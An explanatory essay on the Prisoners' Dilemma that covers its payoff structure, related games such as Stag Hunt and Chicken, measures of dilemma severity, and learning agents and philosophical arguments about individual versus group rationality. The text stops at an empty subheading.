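# The Prisoners' Dilemma and the conflict between individual and group rationality in multi-agent learning

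## The game, the terms and the learners

The Prisoners' Dilemma is a game for two players. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to give up something to help the other. Each does better by not helping, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if neither helps than if both do. The game belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since the 1950s, economists, biologists and philosophers have used it as a simple model of how pursuing self-interest can leave everyone worse off. Machine learning researchers build programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. When several such programs learn side by side, each from its own reward, nothing guarantees a result that is good for all of them. Researchers study this problem with the Prisoners' Dilemma, which is about the simplest setting for it.

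### The prisoners and the matrix

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Tanya and Cinque have been arrested for robbing a bank and are held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each of them the same deal, and each must decide before morning. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each cares far more about their own freedom than about the other's welfare.

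A prisoner who stays silent cooperates (C) with the other prisoner, and one who confesses defects (D). The table shows the outcomes in points instead of prison sentences, and more points are better. The first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row, and the second to the player who picks the column.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
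| Row plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names. A player who defects alone gets the temptation, T = 5. If both players cooperate, each gets the reward, R = 3, and if both defect, each gets the punishment, P = 1. A player who cooperates alone gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Other values create the same dilemma as long as T > R > P > S.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is Row's dominant action, meaning it gives a player a higher payoff than any other action, whatever the other player does. The table is symmetric, so defecting is Column's dominant action too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs.

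A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy is a plan for playing the game, and here it can be as simple as a choice of C or D. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either can gain 2 points by switching to D. If only one cooperates, that player can gain 1 point by switching to D. If both defect, a player who switches to C alone loses 1 point.

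One outcome is Pareto-better than another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-better than mutual defection because each player gets 3 instead of 1. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table with a Pareto-better alternative, since moving from any of the other three makes at least one player worse off. Both players would agree to replace mutual defection, but it is also the only outcome where either player would lose by changing their move alone.

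Many people conclude that the game shows a conflict between individual and group rationality. Individual rationality means choosing what is best for oneself given what one believes about the others. Group rationality means choosing the combination of actions that is best for the players taken together or, in a weaker version, one that the players would not all prefer to replace with another. In this table, the players' points add up to 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if both defect. Mutual defection fails both versions of group rationality, because it has the lowest total and both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

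### Flood, Dresher, Nash and Tucker

The game is older than the story about prisoners. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to think about military strategy. They wanted to know whether people would arrive at a Nash equilibrium, so in January 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play the game a hundred times in a row for pennies.

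Flood and Dresher gave the two players different payoffs, which Roth (1993) reproduces in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. In the order temptation, reward, punishment, sucker's payoff, the row player could get 1, ½, 0 or −1 cents in a round, and the column player 2, 1, ½ or −1. Mutual defection in every round would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents, while mutual cooperation in every round would have earned Row 50 cents and Column a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents, far from the equilibrium but also well short of full cooperation. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the general hypothesis that people play Nash equilibria, and in favour of some principle of splitting the difference.

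Nash read a draft and disagreed, writing that the experiment "really amounts to having the players play one large multimove game". A player who defects in round 10 may do worse in round 11 as a result, so cooperating in round 10 may be in a player's own interest. The argument from dominance does not apply here because it compares payoffs within one round. Nash suggested rotating the opponents and telling nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over, which would come much closer to a hundred separate one-shot games.

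Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comment in their report and added that they would not change their interpretation. They had some support, because Nash granted that the only true equilibrium of a game with exactly a hundred rounds is still to defect in all of them, and the players had not done so. But he argued that nobody can be expected to reason correctly through a hundred rounds, and that one should expect something closer to the play that suits a game with no fixed end, where cooperation backed by a threat can be an equilibrium. The experiment is therefore evidence against Nash equilibrium as a forecast of how people play long games, but we can learn very little from it about the one-shot game.

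The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners in May 1950, when he had to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García (2014) quote his one-page handout in *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* Two men are charged with breaking the law together, and the police hold them separately. If only one confesses, he gets a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free. In the notation above, these payoffs are T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2.

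The phrase "prisoner's dilemma" does not occur in Tucker's handout, which was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", although writers often credit Tucker with the name as well. The phrase first appeared in print in 1957, in *Games and Decisions*, a textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. They already described the story as popular, so the name must have been spreading by word of mouth. The confusion is understandable, because Tucker's page stayed unpublished for decades, and when a journal reprinted it in 1983, the title included the words "The Prisoner's Dilemma". The economist Eric Rasmusen was puzzled by the conflicting citations in the 1980s. Rasmusen (2005) recalls asking the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who referred Rasmusen to Tucker, and Tucker replied with a letter about the handout.

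### What a learning agent is

Tanya and Cinque know the whole payoff table and can reason about it. In the basic case, a learning agent starts without the table and adjusts its behavior based on the numerical payoff it receives after each action.

The general method is reinforcement learning, called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) when there are several agents. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the method as a loop. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent then updates its policy, the rule that gives its probability of each action in each situation. The one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma has only one situation, so the policy is a single number, the probability of playing C.

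There are several ways to do the update. One of the oldest, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, give the general rule, which includes a term for rewards still to come. In a game that ends after one move that term drops out, and what remains is

Q(a) ← (1 − α) · Q(a) + α · r

where Q(a) is the estimate for the action just taken, r is the reward it brought, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of each correction. Say the estimate for D stands at 2, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent defects against a cooperator and receives 5. The new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. The estimate for C stays where it was, because the agent did not play C. Other methods do without such estimates and shift the action probabilities directly, towards whatever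 has been paying well.

An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate could get stuck. If its estimates start at 2 for C and 0 for D, and its partner always cooperates, the agent plays C, receives 3, raises its estimate for C, and keeps playing C. It never tries D, which would have earned it 5. Designers therefore add exploration by having the agent pick at random in some share of rounds, perhaps one in twenty. Exploration lowers reward in the short run, but without it the agent gets no information about the action it is neglecting.

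For a single learner in a stationary environment, Q-learning's estimates provably converge to the true values if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the agent keeps trying every action.

### Why several learners make a moving target

When the partner also learns, the simplest approach is to give each agent its own copy of a single-agent method and change nothing else. Each agent is then an independent learner, which improves its own reward and, as *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) puts it, treats every other agent as part of the environment. This causes trouble because the other agents change their behaviour as they learn.

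The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let q be the probability that the partner cooperates. Then

- playing C pays 3q on average;
- playing D pays 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q on average.

Against a partner who cooperates nine times in ten, C is worth 2.7 and D is worth 4.6. If the partner's policy drifts until it cooperates one time in ten, C is worth 0.3 and D is worth 1.4. The rules of the game have not changed, but every value the first agent had learned is now wrong. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even while its own policy stays fixed, because the others update theirs. For example, if an agent always chose between C and D by tossing a coin, its average payoff would fall from 3.65 to 0.85 over the same drift.

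In many games, the best action also changes as the other agent learns. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best response to an agent that always plays rock but stops being the best once that agent adapts. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, defecting is always the better action. Its advantage over cooperating is 1 + q, which varies with q but is positive for every possible value.

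That does not make the game trivial for a learner, because a learner acts on its estimates, and these go out of date at different speeds. For example, an agent with accurate estimates of 2.7 for C and 4.6 for D defects nearly all the time. If its partner's rate of cooperation then drops abruptly from nine in ten to one in ten, nine more rounds of D at a learning rate of 0.1 bring the estimate for D down to about 2.6 on average. The agent updates its estimate for C only when it happens to explore, so that estimate may still be 2.7. C then briefly looks like the better action, although it never was. The agent switches to C, and its partner must then learn about a changed environment.

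*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) treats this moving-target problem as what distinguishes multi-agent from single-agent learning. The problem also means that the proof of convergence no longer applies, because the proof assumed a stationary environment. According to the overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, though they often do acceptably well in practice. A dominant action therefore does not by itself determine what a pair of learners will do, and finding out requires analysing the particular learning rule or running it.

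### The game as a baseline

Researchers who use the Prisoners' Dilemma as a baseline first measure how much learners cooperate in the basic one-shot game. They then change one feature of the set-up and see whether cooperation changes. Researchers vary six features of the basic game in this way.

- There is a single round. Nobody can return a favour or punish a betrayal.
- The players choose simultaneously, so neither can make their choice depend on the other's. Most multi-agent learning set-ups share this feature.
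- The players cannot make a binding agreement. In one of the contract schemes that Du and colleagues describe, two agents each propose a pair of actions, and if the proposals match, both agents have to carry them out.
- The payoffs are fixed. No authority fines a defector, neither player can hand points to the other, and neither counts the other's points as partly their own.
- Neither player knows how the other reasons. For a program this means no access to the other's policy or to the rule that updates it.
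- There are two actions, and each is a single move. Outside the matrix, cooperation usually comes in degrees and takes time, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to.

Learners may play a "single round" game many thousands of times, since no program learns anything from one round. The game still counts as one-shot because the policy ignores earlier rounds, so the probability of C is the same whether the partner has just cooperated or just defected. Nash's proposal to hide the players' choices from each other until the end would have imposed something similar on people. The separation between rounds is less complete for learners, because each update is a slow response to what the partner did. If the same two agents stay together for the whole of training, the learning rule brings back some of the interaction that Nash complained of in 1950.

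## How the order of the payoffs creates the dilemma

The ordering T > R > P > S contains three comparisons between neighbouring payoffs, and the dilemma needs all three. T > R means that a player whose partner cooperates gains by defecting, by 5 − 3 = 2 points in the table of the bare game. P > S means that a player whose partner defects loses by cooperating, here 1 − 0 = 1 point. R > P means that both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate, here by 2 points each. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, call these differences greed, fear and the value of exchange, respectively. The names refer only to payoffs, so they also apply to programs without feelings.

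Greed and fear combine into one formula. If the partner cooperates with probability q, defecting pays qT + (1 − q)P on average and cooperating pays qR + (1 − q)S. Subtracting one from the other gives

advantage of defecting = q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)

This is an average of greed and fear, weighted by how likely the partner is to cooperate or defect. With the numbers above, it equals 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, as in the previous section. The same quantity pushes many simple learning rules towards D.

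R − P, the amount each player loses when both defect instead of cooperating, does not appear in the formula, so it has no effect on what a self-interested player should do in a single round. It only determines whether mutual defection is worse for the players than mutual cooperation.

### Changing one payoff at a time

Swapping two neighbouring payoffs in the ordering T > R > P > S turns the Prisoners' Dilemma into a different game. *Names for Games* (Bruns, 2015) describes a "periodic table" of two-player games in which such swaps link each game to its neighbours. The ordering has three neighbouring pairs, so three swaps are possible.

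| Change | New order | Advantage of defecting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | T > R > P > S | 1 + q | D |
| T = 2 (Stag Hunt) | R > T > P > S | 1 − 2q | C if q is above 1/2 |
| S = 1.5 (Chicken) | T > R > S > P | 2.5q − 0.5 | C if q is below 1/5 |
| P = 4 (Deadlock) | T > P > R > S | 4 − 2q | D |

With T = 2, players may still defect out of fear but no longer out of greed. This game is called the Stag Hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, while each can catch a hare alone. The rational choice is to do whatever you expect the other player to do, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but each has to trust the other to cooperate.

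A player with no idea what the other will do might treat both actions as equally likely. Defecting is then better if T + P > R + S. At T = 2, both sides equal 3. At T = 2.5, defecting is better, even though mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium and the best outcome for both players. Game theorists call defection the risk-dominant choice in that case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore think the Prisoners' Dilemma is a poor model of the problem of cooperation because its cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation is difficult but possible.

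With S = 1.5, there is greed but no fear, and the game is Chicken. It is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, where swerving is the cooperative move and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The rational choice for each player is to do the opposite of what they expect the other to do. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one player cooperates, and each player prefers the one where the other cooperates. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 1/5 and earns 1.8 points on average, compared with 3 points from mutual cooperation.

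In Deadlock, defecting is dominant, as in the Prisoners' Dilemma, but mutual defection gives each player 4, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so self-interest is consistent with the common interest. Two learners that always defect would look the same in both games, so a high rate of defection is a sign of a problem only if mutual cooperation gives each player more than mutual defection (R > P).

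If both T = 2 and S = 1.5, greed and fear are gone, so cooperating is the dominant strategy. Game theorists call this game Harmony.

Researchers group several of these games as social dilemmas. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) count a game as a social dilemma if R is larger than both P and S, 2R > T + S, and there is greed, fear or both. The Stag Hunt qualifies through fear alone and some versions of Chicken through greed alone, while the Prisoners' Dilemma has both.

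### When mutual cooperation is not the best outcome

The condition 2R > T + S does not follow from the order of the payoffs. If T rises from 5 to 7, the order stays the same and D is still dominant. But when only one player defects, the pair earns 7 + 0 = 7 points, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. Two players who take turns defecting each average 3.5 points per round. In a single round, they could get the same expected payoff by tossing a shared coin to decide who defects.

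Even players who cannot coordinate can do slightly better than 3. If each cooperates independently with probability p, each expects

3p² + 7p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 5p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 5/6, where it is about 3.08. With T = 5 the same calculation gives 1 + 3p − p², which rises until p = 1, so mixing does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a game "pure" if no such mixture beats mutual cooperation for both players. For a symmetric game this requires R to be at least the average of T and S.

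The original table meets the condition 2R > T + S by one point, since 2R = 6 and T + S = 5. The Chicken game with S = 1.5 fails it, because the pair earns 6.5 when only one cooperates and 6 when both do. No Chicken game with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 can meet the condition, because Chicken requires S > P, which makes T + S greater than 6. Leibo and colleagues use a Chicken game that meets it, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0.

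The condition 2R > T + S matters to anyone who measures success by counting cooperative moves. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations of strategies for the repeated game, in which individuals tended to copy strategies with higher payoffs and sometimes switched to a random one. With populations of 1,000, frequent mutation and a memory of two rounds, the strategies reached nearly the maximum payoff whether or not the condition held. They cooperated all the time when 2R was larger and alternated when T + S was larger. A pair that alternates cooperates only half the time, so judging it by its cooperation rate would count it as a failure even though it gets the highest payoff it can.

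A matching condition, T + S > 2P, ensures that the first player to cooperate raises the pair's total. If S were −4, the payoffs would still be in the order of a Prisoners' Dilemma, but a lone cooperator would lower the total from 2 to 1. Willis, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, reserve the term "strict social dilemma" for games in which a player always does better by defecting and each act of cooperation raises the total, whatever the others do. The original table qualifies because the total rises from 2 to 5 when one player cooperates and to 6 when both do.

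### Ties and unequal payoffs

Some versions of the game allow ties. If S rises to 1, it equals P and there is no fear. Both actions then pay 1 against a defector, so defecting is only weakly dominant: never worse than cooperating and sometimes better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a weak Prisoners' Dilemma and mistakenly states that mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, in the sense that neither player can gain by switching. If Row cooperates and Column defects, Row gets 1 either way and Column would fall from 5 to 3 by switching, so this outcome is also an equilibrium. This matters for learning because an agent whose partner always defects has no payoff incentive to stop cooperating.

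The two players can also have different payoffs, as they did in Flood and Dresher's experiment, because the dilemma depends only on the order of each player's own payoffs. We can show that D is dominant and that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection without comparing Row's points with Column's. Adding up the points does require that comparison, so any claim about the pair's total also assumes that the two players' points are comparable.

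The dilemma can remain even if one player has no dominant action. Suppose T falls to 2 for Column only. Column now does better by cooperating if Row cooperates. But D is still dominant for Row, and if Column knows this and expects Row to defect, Column will defect as well. A learner without the payoff table cannot reason this way, but it can still learn to defect from experience, because D gives Column a higher average payoff than C once Row cooperates less than half the time.

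### The donation game

In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c to give the other player a benefit b, where b > c, and a defector does nothing. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Greed and fear both equal c, so the advantage of defecting is c for every value of q.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exchange with this structure. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's. Each can keep their cap or give it away. If each player values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, then T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. This is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point added to every payoff. Leibo and colleagues use the same payoffs for their Prisoners' Dilemma. The table with T = 5 is not a donation game, because its greed is twice its fear.

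The donation game is convenient for studies of learning and evolution.

- A single ratio, c/b, sets the difficulty. *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* (2026) prefers it to b/c because it stays between 0 and 1.
- The condition 2R > T + S always holds, because b > c.
- The incentive to defect stays the same while the partner learns. A similar result holds in populations. If N players all meet one another, cooperators earn c + b/(N − 1) less than defectors on average, however many cooperators there are, according to *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026). The extra term is there because cooperators cannot receive their own gifts.
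- Each act of cooperation adds b − c to the total. Nowak points out that the average payoff, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is therefore exactly the cooperation rate.

Donations can also go one way at a time, which suits experiments where agents keep changing partners. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), nine language-model agents play with c = 1 and b = 5, and in some runs they can gossip about each other. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), each agent starts with 10 units and decides how much to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount.

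Greed and fear are always equal in the donation game, so its results may not carry over to games where they differ.

### How severe is a dilemma?

Payoffs are ordinal if only their order has meaning. There are 78 distinct two-player, two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties, and 12 of them are symmetric, according to *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023). In the Prisoners' Dilemma, the order is enough to identify each player's dominant action and to show that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But it doesn't determine how much a player gains by defecting, which outcome has the highest total payoff, or which action in a Stag Hunt is risk-dominant.

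Kitts and colleagues note that the sizes of greed and fear make no difference in classical game theory as long as the order of the payoffs stays the same. The sizes make a large difference in their simulations, where agents on a grid play against their eight neighbours and then copy the most successful neighbour if it did better than they did. The researchers held R − P at 8, varied greed and fear separately between 0 and 8, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Greed and fear had quite different effects on how much cooperation survived, although the copying rule did not distinguish between them.

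Several measures try to express severity as a number.

Rapoport's K-index, (R − P)/(T − S), is near 1 when greed and fear are small and falls towards 0 as either grows. *Universal scaling for the dilemma strength in evolutionary games* (Wang, Kokubo and colleagues, 2015) develops a scaling called dilemma strength, which treats greed and fear separately and divides each by R − P.

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines a game's selfishness level by adding α times the players' total payoff to what each player receives. The level is the smallest α that makes an outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium. In the original table, a player facing a cooperator would get 3 + 6α for cooperating and 5 + 5α for defecting, so α has to be at least 2. The paper contrasts this measure with the price of anarchy, the highest possible total divided by the total in the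 worst equilibrium, which is 6/2 = 3 here.

Willis and colleagues ask what share of their own payoffs players can keep, giving the rest to each other, before defecting becomes attractive. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5 times the share kept, so the limit is 0.6. Against a defector, the limit is 0.8. The overall limit is 0.6 because cooperating has to be the better choice in both cases.

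The next table compares the original game with one in which greed and fear have changed places.

| Measure | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Greed, fear | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Advantage of defecting | 1 + q | 2 − q |
| K-index | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dilemma strength (greed, fear) | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 |
| Selfishness level | 2 | 1/3 |
| Price of anarchy | 3 | 3 |
| Share players can keep | 0.6 | 0.6 |

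The K-index is the same for both games, although the incentive to defect grows as the partner becomes more cooperative in one and shrinks in the other. The selfishness level drops from 2 to 1/3 because Apt and Schäfer only require that nobody gain by leaving mutual cooperation, so fear doesn't affect it. Willis and colleagues require that cooperating be dominant, so the larger of greed and fear determines their limit. For studies of learning, it seems safest to report greed and fear separately, since the advantage of defecting depends on both.

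Adding 10 to every payoff in the original table lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18, although no player's incentives change. The other measures in the table stay the same.

With greed and fear fixed, dilemma strength falls as the players lose more by both defecting. Arefin, Kabir and colleagues (2020), in *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas*, define that loss as the gap between the average payoff at the social optimum and at the equilibrium, which is R − P in the Prisoners' Dilemma. They argue that a larger gap makes it easier for an added mechanism, such as interaction in a network, to turn defection into cooperation. Without such a mechanism, a larger gap does not encourage cooperation, because R − P does not affect how much a player gains by defecting.

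In the donation game, most of these disagreements disappear. The K-index, both dilemma strengths, the selfishness level and the share that players can keep all depend only on c/b and rank games in the same order. The price of anarchy cannot rank these games because the total payoff at mutual defection is zero.

### More than two players

The public goods game extends the same structure to groups. Suppose three players have 10 points each and can keep them or put them into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally among all three players, whether or not they contributed. A contribution of 10 therefore becomes 15, or 5 points for each player.

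| Others who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |

Keeping the points is better by 5 in every row, so it is dominant. Each player ends up with 10 if all three keep their points and 15 if all three contribute. Each contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by 5 and raises the other two players' payoffs by 5 each, so the group's total goes up by 5.

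When n players contribute to a pot that is multiplied by m and split equally, the dilemma exists if m is between 1 and n. If m is below 1, contributing destroys value. If m is above n, players get back more than they put in, so self-interest is enough to make them contribute.

Apt and Schäfer derive a selfishness level of (1 − m/n)/(m − 1) for this game, which is 1 in the example. It rises to 1.5 with six players and the same multiplier, because each contributor gets back a smaller share, and falls to 1/3 with three players and a multiplier of 2. The price of anarchy is m, so it rises with the multiplier even as contributing becomes less costly.

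Larger groups do not always make cooperation harder. Apt and Schäfer also study a game in which each cooperator loses c once and gives b to every other player. With b = 3 and c = 1, the selfishness level is 0.5 for two players and 0.2 for three, because the same sacrifice helps more players. The effect of group size depends on whether the players divide a fixed benefit or each receive it in full.

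*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to payoffs of this kind. Copies of a model played each other for 200 rounds and could see up to the last 40. In the public goods game, models that developers had tuned on preferences or rewards contributed 42% of the time when each player got back 0.8 of every unit in the pot, and 31% when the return was 0.4. In a three-player donation game, reducing the benefit to the others while keeping the private cost the same lowered cooperation only from 12% to 9%, though at 12% it had little room to fall.

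In some group problems, the incentive to defect depends on how many others cooperate. Suppose that three players each receive 10 points if at least two of them contribute, and that each contributor gives up 4 points. A player who expects exactly one other to contribute gets 6 for contributing and 0 for not contributing, so defecting is not dominant. Nobody contributing is an equilibrium, and so is any outcome with exactly two contributors. The group earns 22 points with two contributors and only 18 with three, because the third contribution adds no benefit.

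## Whether individual and group rationality really conflict

A payoff table can show that both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. We need an argument with four premises to conclude that individual and group rationality conflict.

1. The payoffs cover everything that each player cares about.
2. Neither player's choice affects the other's.
3. A rational agent never takes a dominated action, meaning one that pays less than some alternative whatever the others do.
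4. A rational group never settles for an outcome that all its members would replace with another one open to them.

The first three premises imply that two rational players both defect, while the fourth implies that a rational group of two would not. So a group can be irrational even though everyone in it is rational.

### What the payoffs cover

Suppose Tanya cares about Cinque, and each point he gets is worth a fraction w of a point to her. If he cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to her and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if w > 2/3. If he defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w > 1/4. At w = 0.7, she should therefore cooperate whatever he does.

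This does not refute the argument, because Tanya is no longer in a Prisoners' Dilemma. The points in the table reflected only her own sentence, and the order of her payoffs changes once we include how much she cares about his. If both prisoners give the other's points a weight w between 1/4 and 2/3, they are playing Chicken.

In *Playing Fair* (1994), the economist Ken Binmore makes the same point more strictly by treating payoffs as a record of what a player would choose. T > R means that Tanya would defect if she knew that Cinque had cooperated, and P > S means that she would defect if she knew that he had defected. Since she would defect in either case, not knowing his choice gives her no reason to cooperate. On this reading, defection follows almost by definition. The drawback is that we can't tell from prison terms or sums of money alone whether two people are playing a Prisoners' Dilemma.

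The conflict can arise even when the players are not selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who rationally pursue any goals may achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally. In an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two parents can each save either their own child from a small harm or the other's child from a larger one. If each parent saves their own child, both children suffer the larger harm.

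A program trained by reinforcement learning fits the first premise better than most people do, because its update rule responds only to the reward.

### Whether a group can be irrational

Binmore mainly objects to the idea of a rational group. Tanya can choose a row of the table and Cinque can choose a column, but neither can choose a cell. Mutual cooperation therefore isn't an option for either player, and neither makes a mistake by failing to choose it. The pair also has no preferences of its own, unless we construct some by adding up the points. Binmore sees no paradox, because this game lacks the conditions that make cooperation rational elsewhere.

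Even if we accept all of this, a problem remains, because each player, judging only by their own payoffs, would prefer that both had acted irrationally. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. The theory that each person should do what is best for themselves is self-defeating in this sense, because two people who follow it get 1 point each when they could each get 3 by not following it.

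Parfit denies that this refutes the theory. The theory is about what each person should do given what others do, and by that standard both prisoners were right to defect, since each got 1 point instead of the 0 they would have got by cooperating. It does not imply that everyone will do well if everyone follows it. Parfit holds morality to a different standard because a moral code is meant for everyone together. If every child ends up worse off because all parents do their duty to their own children, that is a reason to revise the code.

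Parfit's version of the conflict seems the most defensible. It doesn't assume a group mind or require adding up the players' points, and Binmore could accept nearly all of it. The remaining dispute is whether a result that is worse for everyone counts as a failure of rationality or is simply bad luck in the game they had to play.

Similar problems can occur within one person, who does have preferences and make choices. In an example that the philosopher Warren Quinn adapted from Parfit, you wear a device that sends an electric current through your body. Every day for ten years, you may collect $1,000 by turning it up one setting, an increase too small to feel. Each step looks worthwhile, but by the end you would give up all the money to go back to the first setting. This case also depends on differences too small to notice, which cause trouble for theories of rationality even without a Prisoners'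 Dilemma.

In Gregory Kavka's example, two sides of you disagree about which snack to buy. Your health-conscious side ranks a granola bar first, then sherbet, then no snack, then gelato. Your taste-conscious side ranks gelato first, then sherbet, then no snack, then the granola bar. If both sides insist on their favourite, you buy nothing, though both would have preferred sherbet. It seems fair to criticise you for that, since you could have considered both rankings and chosen the sherbet, whereas two prisoners in separate cells have nobody who can choose for both of them.

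### Reasoning as a team

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach argued that people can sometimes act as a group even without a leader or a contract. An individual reasoner asks, "What should I do, given what the others will probably do?", whereas a team reasoner asks, "What should we do?" The team reasoner then works out the best combination of actions and does their own part, which in the Prisoners' Dilemma is to cooperate. Sugden set out the idea in *Thinking as a Team* (1993), and Bacharach developed it in *Beyond Individual Choice*, published posthumously in 2006.

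One might object that a team reasoner is just someone who cares about the total payoff, so the table had the wrong payoffs again. In the original table, a team reasoner and someone who wants a high total would both cooperate, because each act of cooperation raises the total.

The difference appears if S falls to −4, so that a lone cooperator makes the total lower than mutual defection would. Individuals who care only about the total should then do whatever they expect the other to do, so two of them can get stuck at mutual defection even though they share a goal. Team reasoners avoid this because they compare combinations of actions, and mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6.

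Bacharach also considered teams whose members may fail to do their part. Suppose each player reasons as a team member with probability v and otherwise defects. If S = −4 and team reasoners cooperate, the expected total payoff is 2 − 2v + 6v², compared with 2 if everyone defects, so cooperating raises the total only if v is above 1/3. If S = 0, the expected total is 2 + 6v − 2v², which is more than 2 for any v above 0.

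This leaves open why anyone should reason as a team member. A player who cares only about their own points still gets 5 by defecting against a team reasoner and 3 by cooperating. Bacharach argued that people do not choose between thinking "I" and thinking "we". The situation prompts one or the other, and only then can we judge their reasoning as rational or irrational. If he is right, the conflict in the Prisoners' Dilemma is over whether the individual or the group is acting, and rational choice theory does not determine which.

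### When the other player thinks like you

The dominance argument assumes that the other player's choice stays the same whichever action you take. If Column automatically copied Row, Row would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Row should cooperate.

Letting Column see Row's move is not enough to produce cooperation. A self-interested Column gains by defecting after either move, and Row, knowing this, defects too. David Hume described such a case in the eighteenth century. Two farmers' corn ripens a day apart, neither trusts the other to return a day's help, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

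The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried to justify cooperation even when neither player can influence the other. In a 1983 *Scientific American* column, he argued that two perfect reasoners with the same problem will reach the same answer, just as two good mathematicians will get the same sum. The players can therefore ignore the outcomes in which they act differently. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so Hofstadter concluded that the right answer must be to cooperate. He called people who reason this way superrational.

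Superrational players don't always cooperate. If T = 7, each does best by cooperating with probability 5/6, the mixture that gave about 3.08 points in the earlier calculation. The superrationality argument also needs a symmetric game, which the dominance argument does not, and there is no agreed way to extend it to asymmetric games like Flood and Dresher's.

Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends, with the original table's payoffs in dollars. Each made a single choice that counted against all nineteen others. Six cooperated and earned $15 each, while fourteen defected and earned $43 each. If all had cooperated, they would have earned $57 each.

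Binmore calls the reasoning a fallacy. If two players really cannot act differently from each other, they are making a single choice between them, and unsurprisingly it should be C. If they can act differently, each has to consider what would happen if only they switched, and switching to D gives that player a higher payoff. Rational players will end up making the same choice, but that choice could also be D.

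#### Putting a number on similarity

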